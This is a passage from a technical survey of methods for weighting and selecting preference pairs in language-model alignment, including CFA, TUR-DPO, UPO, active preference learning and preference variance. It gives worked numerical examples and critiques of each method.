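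The closest thing to a test of selection is a version that draws pairs from the five highest- and five lowest-scoring responses while keeping the number of training steps the same. Accuracy fell in three of the four settings and rose slightly in the other, for an average drop of 1.3 points. Pairing the most extreme responses therefore seems to help a little. Random pairs would also include responses from the middle of the ranking, which might make the drop larger, but they would be more varied.

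In a second round of training, Phi-3's average consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, while the accuracy of its biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting after 25 passes over the training data. A developer who monitored only the consistency score would have concluded that the model was improving.

More recent work on long answers also trains the model to state its confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model writes its answer as separate claims and gives each a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to match the results of checking the claims against external knowledge. The model can then omit claims in which it has little confidence. This training requires a source of correct answers, which ACPO was designed to work without.

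### Uncertainty as an input to a reward model

Semantic entropy is the same for every response to a prompt, but it might still help a reward model judge them. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *UAlign* on short trivia and science questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed the semantic entropy and the share of answers that were correct. They call this share confidence, though computing it requires known answers. They trained two models to predict these numbers from the question alone. They then trained a reward model to judge whether an answer was correct, given the question, the answer and both numbers. Finally, they trained the policy against this reward model by reinforcement learning, with the two predictions in the policy's prompt.

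The table averages the reward model's accuracy over four sets of questions.

| Extra inputs to the reward model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| Confidence | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 79.2% |

Entropy alone made almost no difference on average, and it lowered accuracy for both models on SciQ, a set of science questions. Ten matching answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong, so the reward model cannot use entropy to distinguish the two cases. Adding confidence solves this problem, and entropy then adds a little more than one point.

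The policies show a similar pattern. Xue and colleagues call a question known if at least one of the ten samples was correct. On the three question sets used in training, Llama-3 answered 70.7% of known questions correctly with the full method, 70.2% with confidence alone, 67.5% with entropy alone, and 68.0% with reinforcement learning that used neither. Mistral also did worse with entropy alone (65.5%) than with neither (68.1%).

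Like the error-detection scores for semantic entropy, these accuracies do not show how well the reward model ranks two answers to the same question. If nine of ten sampled answers to a question are correct, a reward model could be 90% accurate on them by predicting from the question alone that every answer is correct.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the policy so that agreement among its samples is a better sign of correctness. One part of the reward is for correct answers, and another draws correct samples into a single semantic cluster while keeping wrong ones dispersed. The training needs questions with known answers. If the effect carries over to prompts without known answers, the size of a response's cluster would become a better guide to which response to choose.

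## Weighting pairs by the reliability of their responses

A developer can give a doubtful preference pair a weight between zero and one, so that the model still learns from it but is harmed less if the label is wrong.

Weights help most with pairs of middling reliability. Suppose 1,000 pairs have labels that are 90% accurate, another 1,000 have labels that are 75% accurate, and all 2,000 concern the same preference. The training signal is the total weight of the correct labels minus that of the wrong ones, and the ratio of its expected value to its standard deviation measures how clearly it stands out from the noise. This ratio is 39.0 with equal weights, 42.2 without the less accurate group, and 45.9 with the best possible weights, which are 1 and 0.3. If the second group's labels are only 60% accurate, the best weights give 42.7, hardly better than dropping the group. Weights also help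 when the doubtful pairs cover subjects that no other pairs cover.

### Three ways to change a pair's influence

A developer can multiply a pair's loss by a weight $w$, divide the DPO strength parameter $\beta$ by a scale $q$ for that pair, or require the policy to reach a larger margin $m$. If $u$ is DPO's margin at the usual $\beta$, the three losses are

$$-w\log\sigma(u), \qquad -\log\sigma(u/q), \qquad -\log\sigma(u-m)$$

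The direction of the update, $g(y_c) - g(y_r)$, stays the same in all three cases. The factors that multiply it are

$$w\,\beta\,\sigma(-u), \qquad \frac{\beta}{q}\,\sigma(-u/q), \qquad \beta\,\sigma(m-u)$$

The table gives the size of these factors relative to plain DPO's first update.

| Change to the loss | Policy ranks the pair against its label ($u=-3$) | Start of training ($u=0$) | Policy has learned the pair ($u=3$) |
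|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| $\beta$ halved ($q=2$) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Margin of 1 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 0.24 |

Giving a pair a weight of 0.5 halves its update throughout training. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect at first, but the policy then has to move further before the loss levels off, so the pair's later updates are almost twice as large as in plain DPO. Requiring a margin strengthens the update throughout, so it suits pairs with a clear preference, while a doubtful pair would need a small or negative margin.

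The methods also differ in where the loss is smallest. If 80% of judges prefer one response in a pair and training uses all their labels, plain DPO's loss on that pair is smallest at $u = \log 4$, or 1.39. Weighting the pair changes how much it counts relative to other pairs but does not move this minimum. Halving $\beta$ moves it to 2.77, so the policy ends up further from the reference model.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) published an early comparison of two of these approaches in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained five reward models on different subsets of the same data and used the spread of the five scores, $s(y)$, as the uncertainty of response $y$. One version of their loss adds $s(y_c) - s(y_r)$ to $u$, which weakens the update when the chosen response is more uncertain than the rejected one. If both responses are equally uncertain, the two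 terms cancel and the pair keeps its full influence.

The other version avoids the cancellation by multiplying each response's implicit reward by $e^{s(y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. This amounts to raising $\beta$ for uncertain responses. The multiplier is greater than one, so an uncertain pair starts with a larger update than in plain DPO. If both multipliers are 1.3, the first update is 1.3 times as large as in plain DPO, but by $u=3$ the update is only about half as large as plain DPO's at that point.

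Multiplication did better with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). The average reward on 500 test prompts was −0.001 for plain DPO, 0.021 for the added margin and 0.099 for multiplication, each with a standard error of 0.011. But the reward models used to estimate uncertainty were also used to score the results, and they scored the preferred response higher in only 67% of test pairs.

### Why weights need a common average

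Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes the size of the updates without favouring any pair. Suppose the average gradient for one parameter is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.001, so plain gradient descent changes the parameter by 0.00002. Giving every pair a weight of 0.5 reduces the gradient to 0.01 and the change to 0.00001, just as halving the learning rate would. Comparing plain DPO with weighted DPO whose weights average 0.65 would therefore also compare two learning rates. Dividing each weight by the dataset average removes this difference. Weights of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, in equal numbers, become 1.23, 1.00 and 0.77.

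The problem is smaller with AdamW, a common optimiser in language-model training. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. In the example, 0.02/0.02 and 0.01/0.01 both give 1, so the constant cancels. The constant can still matter if the developer caps the size of the gradient or adds another, unweighted loss term.

A learned scale can also end up nearly the same for every prompt. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) describe an early experiment in which they learned a scale $q$ for each prompt while training the policy. They allowed values between 0.5 and 2, and the learned scales averaged 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The resulting policy won 52.6% of comparisons with a policy trained at $q=1$ (95% confidence interval 48.2% to 57.0%). In their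 main method, they force the geometric mean of the scales to equal one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a score for how unusual an answer is to build a set of answers with a known chance of containing a right one. The developer first scores the known right answers to a group of questions, called the calibration set, and chooses a threshold so that the desired share of those scores fall at or below it. For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

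With 100 calibration questions and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 81st smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls within the threshold, called coverage, is therefore at least 81/101, or 80.2%. For a target of 50%, the threshold is the 51st smallest score and the coverage is 50.5%.

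The guarantee holds regardless of the model or the quality of the score, but a poor score reaches the promised coverage only by letting many wrong answers into the set. The promised coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 questions and a target of 80%, the true coverage typically varies by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another.

A set with high coverage can still contain mostly wrong answers. Suppose each question has one right answer, sets with 50% coverage contain one answer each, and sets with 80% coverage contain four. Over 100 questions, 50 of the 100 answers in the 50% sets are right (50%), compared with 80 of the 400 answers in the 80% sets (20%).

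### Conformal Feedback Alignment

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, use conformal prediction to weight preference pairs. They argue that a preference label is only as trustworthy as the responses it compares, whereas earlier weighting methods had concentrated on the reliability of the label. Their method, CFA, scores each response by how unusual it is among samples for the same prompt:

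$$s(x,y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2\,\text{sim}(y, y_{\text{top}})$$

Here $F(y)$ is how often the response occurs, $H(x)$ is the normalised entropy of all the responses to the prompt, and the last term is the response's similarity to the most common one. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. A low score means the response is typical. The entropy term cannot change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it can exclude all of them from a prediction set when the samples disagree. If token probabilities are available, CFA can use the response's negative log-probability as the score instead.

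In the Suez Canal example, six responses give 1869, three give 1867 and one gives 1859, so the normalised entropy is 0.39 (0.90 nats out of a possible 2.30). If both constants are 0.5, frequencies are shares of the sample, and responses with different years have a similarity of 0.80, the scores are −0.90 for 1869, −0.50 for 1867 and −0.30 for 1859. If calibration gave thresholds of −0.8 for 50% coverage and −0.4 for 80%, the 50% set would contain only 1869, and the 80% set would also contain 1867.

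CFA builds two sets, A and B, with different coverage, and weights a pair by the sets to which its responses belong:

$$w = \begin{cases} q_A & \text{if both responses are in A} \\ q_B & \text{if both are in B} \\ (q_A+q_B)/2 & \text{if they are from different sets} \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues call $q_A$ and $q_B$ quantiles, but these are presumably coverage levels rather than score thresholds, because the weight must be between 0 and 1 and the thresholds can be negative. With the main settings of 80% and 50%, the possible weights are then 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5. The loss is DPO's loss times the weight, $-w\log\sigma(u)$. The largest weight is only 1.6 times the smallest, so the weighting is mild.

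Chen and colleagues tested CFA on summaries of Reddit posts, general instructions, and long answers to questions. For each model and dataset, they generated new responses and had GPT-4 and AlpacaFarm, a framework that simulates human feedback, label between 52,000 and 105,000 pairs. They trained with AdamW, so the average weight probably mattered little. GPT-4o then graded the trained models' responses from 0 to 100 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and expression. The table shows the average grade with plain DPO, then with CFA.

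| Model | Summaries | Instructions | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65.68, 67.30 | 90.88, 92.12 | 71.68, 72.25 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 56.70, 57.44 | 81.55, 82.90 | 74.70, 75.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.85, 55.01 | 89.82, 90.97 | 75.91, 76.42 |

The gains range from 0.49 to 1.62 points and average 0.98. Plain DPO had improved on supervised fine-tuning by an average of 1.75 points, so CFA's further gain was more than half that size. Using the weights to train a reward model for reinforcement learning gave gains of 0.31 to 1.51 points. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, but CFA did better in all 18 comparisons.

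In direct comparisons, GPT-4o preferred CFA's summaries to plain DPO's 56.2% of the time for Llama2-7B, 64.3% for Llama3.1-8B and 57.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama3.1-8B had the highest win rate but the smallest gain in average grade.

The next table compares CFA with other weights for Llama2-7B on summaries.

| Source of the weight | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Conformal sets (CFA) | 67.30 |
| Probability that the judge gave to its verdict | 66.75 |
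| Likelihood of the responses under the policy (a method called WPO) | 66.26 |
| None (plain DPO) | 65.68 |
| Confidence that the judge stated when asked | 65.48 |

Weighting pairs by the judge's own probability provided about two thirds of CFA's gain without extra sampling, but it requires access to the judge's token probabilities. Weighting by the judge's stated confidence did slightly worse than using no weights.

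### The direction of CFA's weights

CFA gives more weight to the set with higher coverage, on the grounds that it is more reliable. But the responses in the 50% set have lower scores, which means they are more common or closer to the most common response. The 80% set contains all those responses and adds less typical ones. If typical responses are more reliable, which is the assumption behind the score, then it appears the 50% set should get more weight.

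The overlap also makes the formula ambiguous. Responses that give 1869 are in both sets, so the first two lines of the formula both apply to a pair of them. If the software checks the wider set first, these pairs get 0.8 and no pair gets 0.5. If it assigns each response to the narrowest set that contains it, a pair of 1869 responses gets 0.5 and a pair of 1867 responses gets 0.8. CFA may instead build a separate pool of responses for each coverage level, as a diagram in the paper suggests. The same response could then get either weight, depending on its pool.

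Even with the direction reversed, CFA's weight would differ from ScPO's vote margin. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses does not change CFA's weight, so the weight cannot be used to detect a label that contradicts the majority. A pair with a common chosen response and an unusual rejected one is the safest by the vote margin, but CFA gives it the middle weight.

Favouring less typical responses might still help. Two very common responses to a prompt are probably too similar for the policy to learn much from them, so giving such pairs less weight would do little harm. Chen and colleagues do not report a run with the same weights shuffled among the pairs, which would test whether it matters which pairs get the high weights. They also do not report a run with 0.8 and 0.5 exchanged, which would test whether favouring less typical responses works better than favouring more typical ones.

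They did vary the higher coverage level from 60% to 90% while keeping the lower one at 50%. Results were best at 70% to 80% and worst at 60%, which they attribute to the weights becoming too similar. This is some evidence that the weights matter. However, CFA still beat plain DPO at 60%, where the weights would range only from 0.5 to 0.6, so part of its advantage may come from something else, possibly the training data. The paper does not make clear whether plain DPO used the newly generated responses or the original ones.

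The sampling temperature also affects what the score measures. Without token probabilities, CFA needs responses that repeat, so it samples at a temperature of 0.15. If a model has three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, their probabilities at 0.15 are 0.990, 0.010 and almost zero. The most common response then looks nearly certain, whether or not it is right. Low temperatures also produce similar responses, which make weak training pairs.

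The version of CFA that uses token probabilities samples at a temperature of 0.7. It scored 68.04 on Llama2-7B's summaries, compared with 67.40 for the version that counts repeats. The two versions differ in both temperature and how they score responses, so either difference could account for the improvement.

Calibration is another weak point. Chen and colleagues calibrated on 100 examples per dataset and acknowledge that a small calibration set can make the reliability estimates inaccurate. The coverage guarantee also requires a definition of a correct summary, which they do not give. For summaries, it is probably safest to treat the coverage levels as settings to tune rather than as probabilities of being right.

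### Spread across repeated reasoning graphs

A developer can also measure reliability from a single response by analysing it several times. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn a response into a graph, with claims as points and arrows showing which claims support which. It repeats the extraction three times with small changes to the prompt or temperature. If the graphs differ, it treats the reasoning as fragile and reduces the pair's weight.

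The uncertainty of a response has two parts. The first is the spread across its graphs, which combines the variance of a structure score with a measure of how far the graphs' paths or links differ. The structure score falls when a graph contains circular arguments, unsupported claims or contradictions. The second part comes from a separate verifier, which estimates the probability that each claim is correct. A claim with a probability of 0.5 adds the most uncertainty. If $\bar U$ is the average uncertainty of the two responses, the pair weight is

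$$w = \frac{1.2}{1+\bar U}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0.05 to 1}$$

A pair with an average uncertainty of 0.2 or less gets full weight, and a pair with 1.4 gets half. The median weight on GSM8K was 0.69, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.74. The weight would reach its lower limit only at an uncertainty of 23, so the limit probably never applies.

TUR-DPO also adds a graph-based reward to DPO's margin. Abas and colleagues tested the weight and the reward separately, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

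| Version | GSM8K | Open-domain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 58.7 | 41.8 |
| Weights only | 58.9 | 42.1 |
| Graph-based reward only | 60.3 | 43.4 |
| Weights and reward | 62.8 | 45.1 |

With the weights alone, the model solved only about three more of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Adding them to the reward raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and Abas and colleagues do not explain why the combination works so much better. Repeated extraction seemed to help within the full method. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.7% with one graph per response, where there is no spread to measure, and 62.8% with three. A fourth graph added only 0.1 points.

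The published loss adds $\gamma\,\Delta r$ to $u$, where $\Delta r$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. A pair therefore gets a smaller update when its chosen response has the better graph. If $\gamma\,\Delta r$ is 1, the first factor falls from 0.50 to 0.27, and if it is −1, the factor rises to 0.73. Pairs whose labels contradict the graphs would have the most influence, which should make wrong labels more harmful. Yet when Abas and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, TUR-DPO's score on GSM8K fell less than plain DPO's, from 62.8 to 55.9 compared with 58.7 to 47.6. The software may subtract $\gamma\,\Delta r$ instead of adding it, which could explain the discrepancy.

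Abas and colleagues recommend random weights as a control but report no such run.

Repeated extraction needs no new responses, so it is convenient for a fixed dataset. But it measures how consistently a model interprets one response, not how often the policy would give that response. A clear but wrong solution could produce the same graph every time, and only the verifier might detect the error. If the policy usually reaches a different answer, sampling eight solutions would show the disagreement.

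### Weights from estimators and learned scales

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, train an additional model, the estimator, to predict whether a pair's label is correct. Their method, UPO, runs the estimator ten times on each pair with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability on run $t$ and $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, the uncertainty is

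$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} p_t\Big) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} H(p_t)$$

$I$ measures only how much the runs disagree. If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, it is 0.37 nats. If all ten give 0.5, it is zero, so UPO treats the pair as reliable even though the runs agree that it is a toss-up. It is also zero if all ten give the same probability close to 0, which means the estimator consistently predicts a wrong label.

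UPO uses this value to both select and weight pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, Zephyr-7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 9.12% with plain DPO and 13.04% with UPO. Removing the loss weight lowered it to 12.70%, and removing the estimator lowered it to 10.84%, so most of the estimator's benefit came from selecting pairs.

The loss weight is hard to interpret. It sets the mix of the loss for the given label and the loss for the reversed one. The published formula always gives the reversed label at least half the weight, so Wang and colleagues presumably used a different formula in their code.

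The dropout estimate requires labelled pairs to train the estimator. Sampling responses requires no labels, but it cannot show whether a reward model has ranked two responses wrongly, which is the error UPO is designed to detect.

Khorasani and colleagues learn a scale for each prompt and use it to change $\beta$. Their data include a strength rating $k$ from 1 to 3 for each preference, which they use as a required margin. The loss is

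$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{u-k}{q(x)}\Big)$$

To learn $q(x)$, they train five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compute $u$ for the pairs each pilot was not trained on. They then train a small network to predict the scale from the prompt. During this training, pairs with $u$ below $k$ push the scale up, and pairs with $u$ above $k$ push it down. The network stays fixed while they train the final policy.

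A larger scale lowers $\beta$, whereas Houliston and colleagues' multiplication raises it for uncertain responses. The two methods deal with different kinds of uncertainty. If judges' verdicts on a prompt are noisy, a 60–40 split may reflect a large difference in quality, so the policy should move further for the same split. If the estimate of quality is uncertain, the policy should move less.

The strongest version of the method also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model as judge, it won 65.3% of comparisons with plain DPO on 800 prompts. The same method with every scale set to one won 56.6%. Compared directly, the learned scale beat the constant one 57.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.0%. This control isolates the effect of the scale better than anything in the CFA experiments, although each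 policy was trained only once. The learned scale also requires five extra training runs for the pilots.

The control does not show that the scale measures uncertainty, because, as Khorasani and colleagues point out, the scale may also reflect the difficulty of the task or errors in the pilots. In an earlier version, they trained the network to predict how much annotators disagreed, and its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with actual disagreement on unseen prompts. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with that scale won 54.4% of comparisons with plain DPO on 800 prompts, while one trained with the same margins and no scale won 50.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, but the scale did at least as well as no scale despite being almost unrelated to disagreement. Shuffling the scales among prompts would test whether their values matter.

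Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only one pair, which is not enough to determine a separate scale for each prompt, so the network has to generalise from other prompts. A developer who samples eight responses to a prompt can estimate its semantic entropy directly, without labels. But that entropy would be a useful scale only if it predicted noise in the judges' verdicts.

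## Choosing which prompts and pairs to have labelled

Pair weights apply to labels the developer has already paid for. When labels are expensive, the developer first has to choose which pairs to send to the judge. The prompts that ScPO drops because their samples disagree may be the ones most worth labelling.

### The case for seeking uncertainty

A predictable label provides little information. Suppose a well-calibrated reward model predicts the verdict on one pair with 95% confidence and the verdict on another with 50%. The expected information is 0.20 nats from the first label and 0.69 nats from the second. At the same price, the second label appears to offer more than three times as much information.

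The advantage disappears if judges are evenly divided on the second pair. Uncertain pairs can also be redundant. If a model is weak on tax law, its 200 most uncertain pairs might all concern tax, and after the first 20 labels the rest would add little. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* gives this redundancy as the reason that selecting pairs by epistemic uncertainty alone did no better than random selection. Its method also favours varied prompts, and needed 33% fewer labels on one dataset and 68% fewer on another. The labels were used to train a reward model, and the method measures that model's uncertainty directly. DPO trains a policy instead, so researchers have had to find other signals.

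### Active preference learning

Muldrew and colleagues adapted the idea to DPO in early 2024. The full version of their method repeats six steps until the label budget runs out. The numbers here are for summarising Reddit posts.

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random.
2. Sample eight responses to each prompt, estimate the predictive entropy, and keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest values.
3. Generate a pair of responses to each remaining prompt.
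4. Compute the gap in implicit reward, $|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|$, and keep the 128 pairs with the largest gaps.
5. Have GPT-4 label those pairs and add them to the training set.
6. Reset the policy to its starting point and train it with DPO on all the pairs labelled so far.

Step 2 selects prompts on which the policy's responses vary widely, whereas step 4 selects the pairs that the policy, acting as its own reward model, ranks most confidently. Muldrew and colleagues want confident rankings because some will be wrong, and DPO makes its largest updates on confident mistakes.

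The argument depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let $d$ be the gap and $q$ the probability that the judge disagrees with the policy's ranking. The average of the factor that scales the DPO step is

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-d) + q\,\sigma(d)$$

With a gap of 3 and a 30% chance that the label disagrees with the policy, the average step size is 0.32, compared with 0.50 for a pair on which the policy has no preference. Large-gap pairs therefore produce smaller steps on average unless the policy is wrong more than half the time. But in this example the policy's mistakes account for 90% of the total step size, so training concentrates on correcting them. Muldrew and colleagues examined the pairs they had acquired with the gap rule and found many confident mistakes.

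The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output, averaged over nine training runs. GPT-4 compared the film-review model's output with that of the same model before training, and the summarisation model's output with human-written summaries.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
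| Film reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are between 0.4 and 1.7 points. Selecting by gap beat random selection in every row, by one to six points, and on film reviews about 512 selected labels did as well as 768 random ones. Selecting by entropy alone never beat random selection by more than two points. With only 128 labels, all the rules performed about equally, as expected, because every implicit reward is zero before training and so the gap rule cannot rank the pairs.

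Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap without the entropy, partly because the entropy step adds computation. For summaries, selecting by the gap alone requires 32 sampled responses per label, compared with more than 500 when the entropy step is added and two for random selection. Their models had about 800 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. A 2026 retest by Oh and colleagues found random selection hard to beat.

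### Preference variance

Predictive entropy does not show whether any of the varied responses is better than the others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure that directly. They sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model $r$, and convert each difference in score into a predicted preference. The preference variance is

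$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

The mean preference is always one half, because each pair appears in both orders. The preference variance ranges from zero, when all responses score the same, to 0.25, when every comparison is certain. Eight limericks of equal quality have a preference variance near zero, even if their wording is very different.

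Preference variance also differs from the gap between the best and worst scores. If five responses score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the variance is 0.12. Scores of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0 have twice the gap but a variance of only 0.10, because one outlier affects fewer comparisons and the sigmoid flattens large differences. A reward model that badly misjudges one response therefore distorts the variance less than the gap.

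#### Why low variance should mean a weak signal

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most $C \cdot \text{PVar}^{1/3}$, where $C$ depends on $\beta$, the length of the responses, and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The proof divides the pairs at a threshold $c$:

- If a predicted preference is within $c$ of one half, the pair is nearly a tie. The gradients of exact ties cancel on average, so these pairs contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$.
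- By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most a fraction $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the total, and each has a bounded gradient.

The sum $c + \text{PVar}/c^2$ is smallest at $c = (2\,\text{PVar})^{1/3}$, so the bound is proportional to the cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 125 therefore lowers the bound only by a factor of five. The bound is only an upper limit, so high variance does not guarantee a large gradient.

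A more serious problem is that the theorem uses the preferences implied by the policy, which are all exactly one half at the start of training. The variance is then zero for every prompt, so the theorem wrongly implies that DPO cannot take a first step. The error arises because the proof draws the chosen and rejected responses independently, as if the labels were assigned at random.

Putting the judge back gives a similar result that holds at the start. If $p^*$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy, the gradient averaged over samples and labels is

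$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^* - p_\theta)\,(g(y_1)-g(y_2))\big]$$

At the first step $p_\theta$ is one half, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this average to

$$\beta\,\sqrt{\text{PVar}^*(x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|g(y_1)-g(y_2)\|^2}$$

where $\text{PVar}^*$ is the variance of the judge's preferences. A reward model that resembles the judge can estimate it before any labelling. The limit applies only to the average over many labels, because DPO still takes a full-sized step on each near-tie.

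Guo and colleagues' second theorem relates their reward model's variance to the policy's, but its error terms are too large to be useful. One of them is twice the largest difference between the policy's implicit reward and the reward model's score. A difference of 0.125 makes that term as large as the highest possible variance, and reward models commonly give scores of several units. The support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

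#### High-variance prompts against random ones

Guo and colleagues trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. They used the highest-scoring of the five responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model and prompts | High variance | Random | Low variance |
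|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-variance prompts beat random ones by an average of 1.9 points in the table and 1.6 points when Guo and colleagues repeated the runs with $\beta = 0.01$. Each win rate has a standard error of one to two points, so most of the individual leads could be chance, but high variance was ahead in all eight comparisons, and in all eight on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Using the low-variance half instead of random prompts did little harm, lowering the win rate by about 0.7 points in the table and raising it by 0.3 points at the lower $\beta$.

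These runs saved no labels, because the reward model scored every response to compute the variance, and those same scores determined the pairs. The method can reduce labelling costs only if the pairs are labelled by a judge more expensive than the reward model. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained on the existing labelled pairs in UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts, using only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance.

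| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All prompts | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

The selected tenth beat the full set on all three measures, though by no more than 1.8 points. Most of the labels were clearly unnecessary, but the result doesn't show that variance identified the useful ones, because Guo and colleagues did not train on a random 10%. If performance levels off after a few thousand pairs, a random tenth might have done as well. The variance also came from Llama's own responses, while the labelled pairs contained responses from other models, so the two labelled responses to a high-variance prompt could still have been equally good.

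### Choosing pairs by distance

Both of these methods need some estimate of reward. A less compute-intensive approach uses only the similarity between responses. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) averages a language model's final hidden states over each response, leaving out the prompt, and compares the resulting embeddings. Similar responses might teach finer distinctions, but they are harder to judge than dissimilar ones, and judges are more likely to mislabel them.

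The first test of this used Reddit posts with three replies each, which offer three possible pairs. The metric was the average margin in implicit reward that the trained model gave to preferred replies in test pairs.

| Pair selected | Phi-1.5 | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.78 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Random | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.18 |
| Most dissimilar | 1.22 | 2.33 | 3.28 |
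| Nearest to the centres of two clusters | 1.41 | 2.54 | 3.65 |

The last rule did best. With three replies, clustering normally groups the two most similar ones, which are equally close to their shared centre, so the rule pairs the third reply with either of them. In effect, it only rules out the most similar pair. Avoiding near-duplicates therefore seems to matter more than finding the greatest distance, which is consistent with gradients nearly cancelling for similar responses.

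Zhang and colleagues then used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has one pair of responses per prompt. They trained on the half of the pairs with the more dissimilar responses, the half with the more similar responses, or a random half. Training on dissimilar pairs reached the random run's final margin with 28% to 65% fewer labels. When GPT-4 relabelled 200 pairs from each group, it agreed with the original labels most often on the dissimilar pairs and least often on the similar ones.

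The improvement in actual responses is less certain. Across six combinations of model and dataset, models trained on dissimilar pairs had win rates one to five points higher than those trained on random pairs, averaging 3.5 points higher. Models trained on similar pairs had almost the same average win rate as those trained on random pairs. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of more than four points. Zhang and colleagues report a 90% margin of error of 0.0074, but their standard errors give a margin of about 0.07, or seven points, which is larger than any of the leads.

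#### Typical but different responses

The most dissimilar response in a large sample may simply be a bad one. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, guard against this by choosing responses that are typical of the sample but unlike each other. For a pair from $N$ samples, their method, AEPO, maximises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\neq 1}s(y_1,y_j) + \frac1N\sum_{j\neq 2}s(y_2,y_j) - \lambda\,s(y_1,y_2)$$

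where $s$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the importance of diversity. The first two terms are high for responses close to many others, which Jinnai and Honda treat as a sign of quality.

In the Suez Canal example, with the same similarities as before, AEPO picks two responses that give the majority answer, 1869, if $\lambda$ is below 0.3. Above 0.3, it pairs 1869 with 1867, the second most common answer. ScPO would instead reject 1859, the rarest answer. With $\lambda$ above 0.3, the judge therefore chooses between the policy's two most common answers, which is a sensible use of a label if the judge knows the answer.

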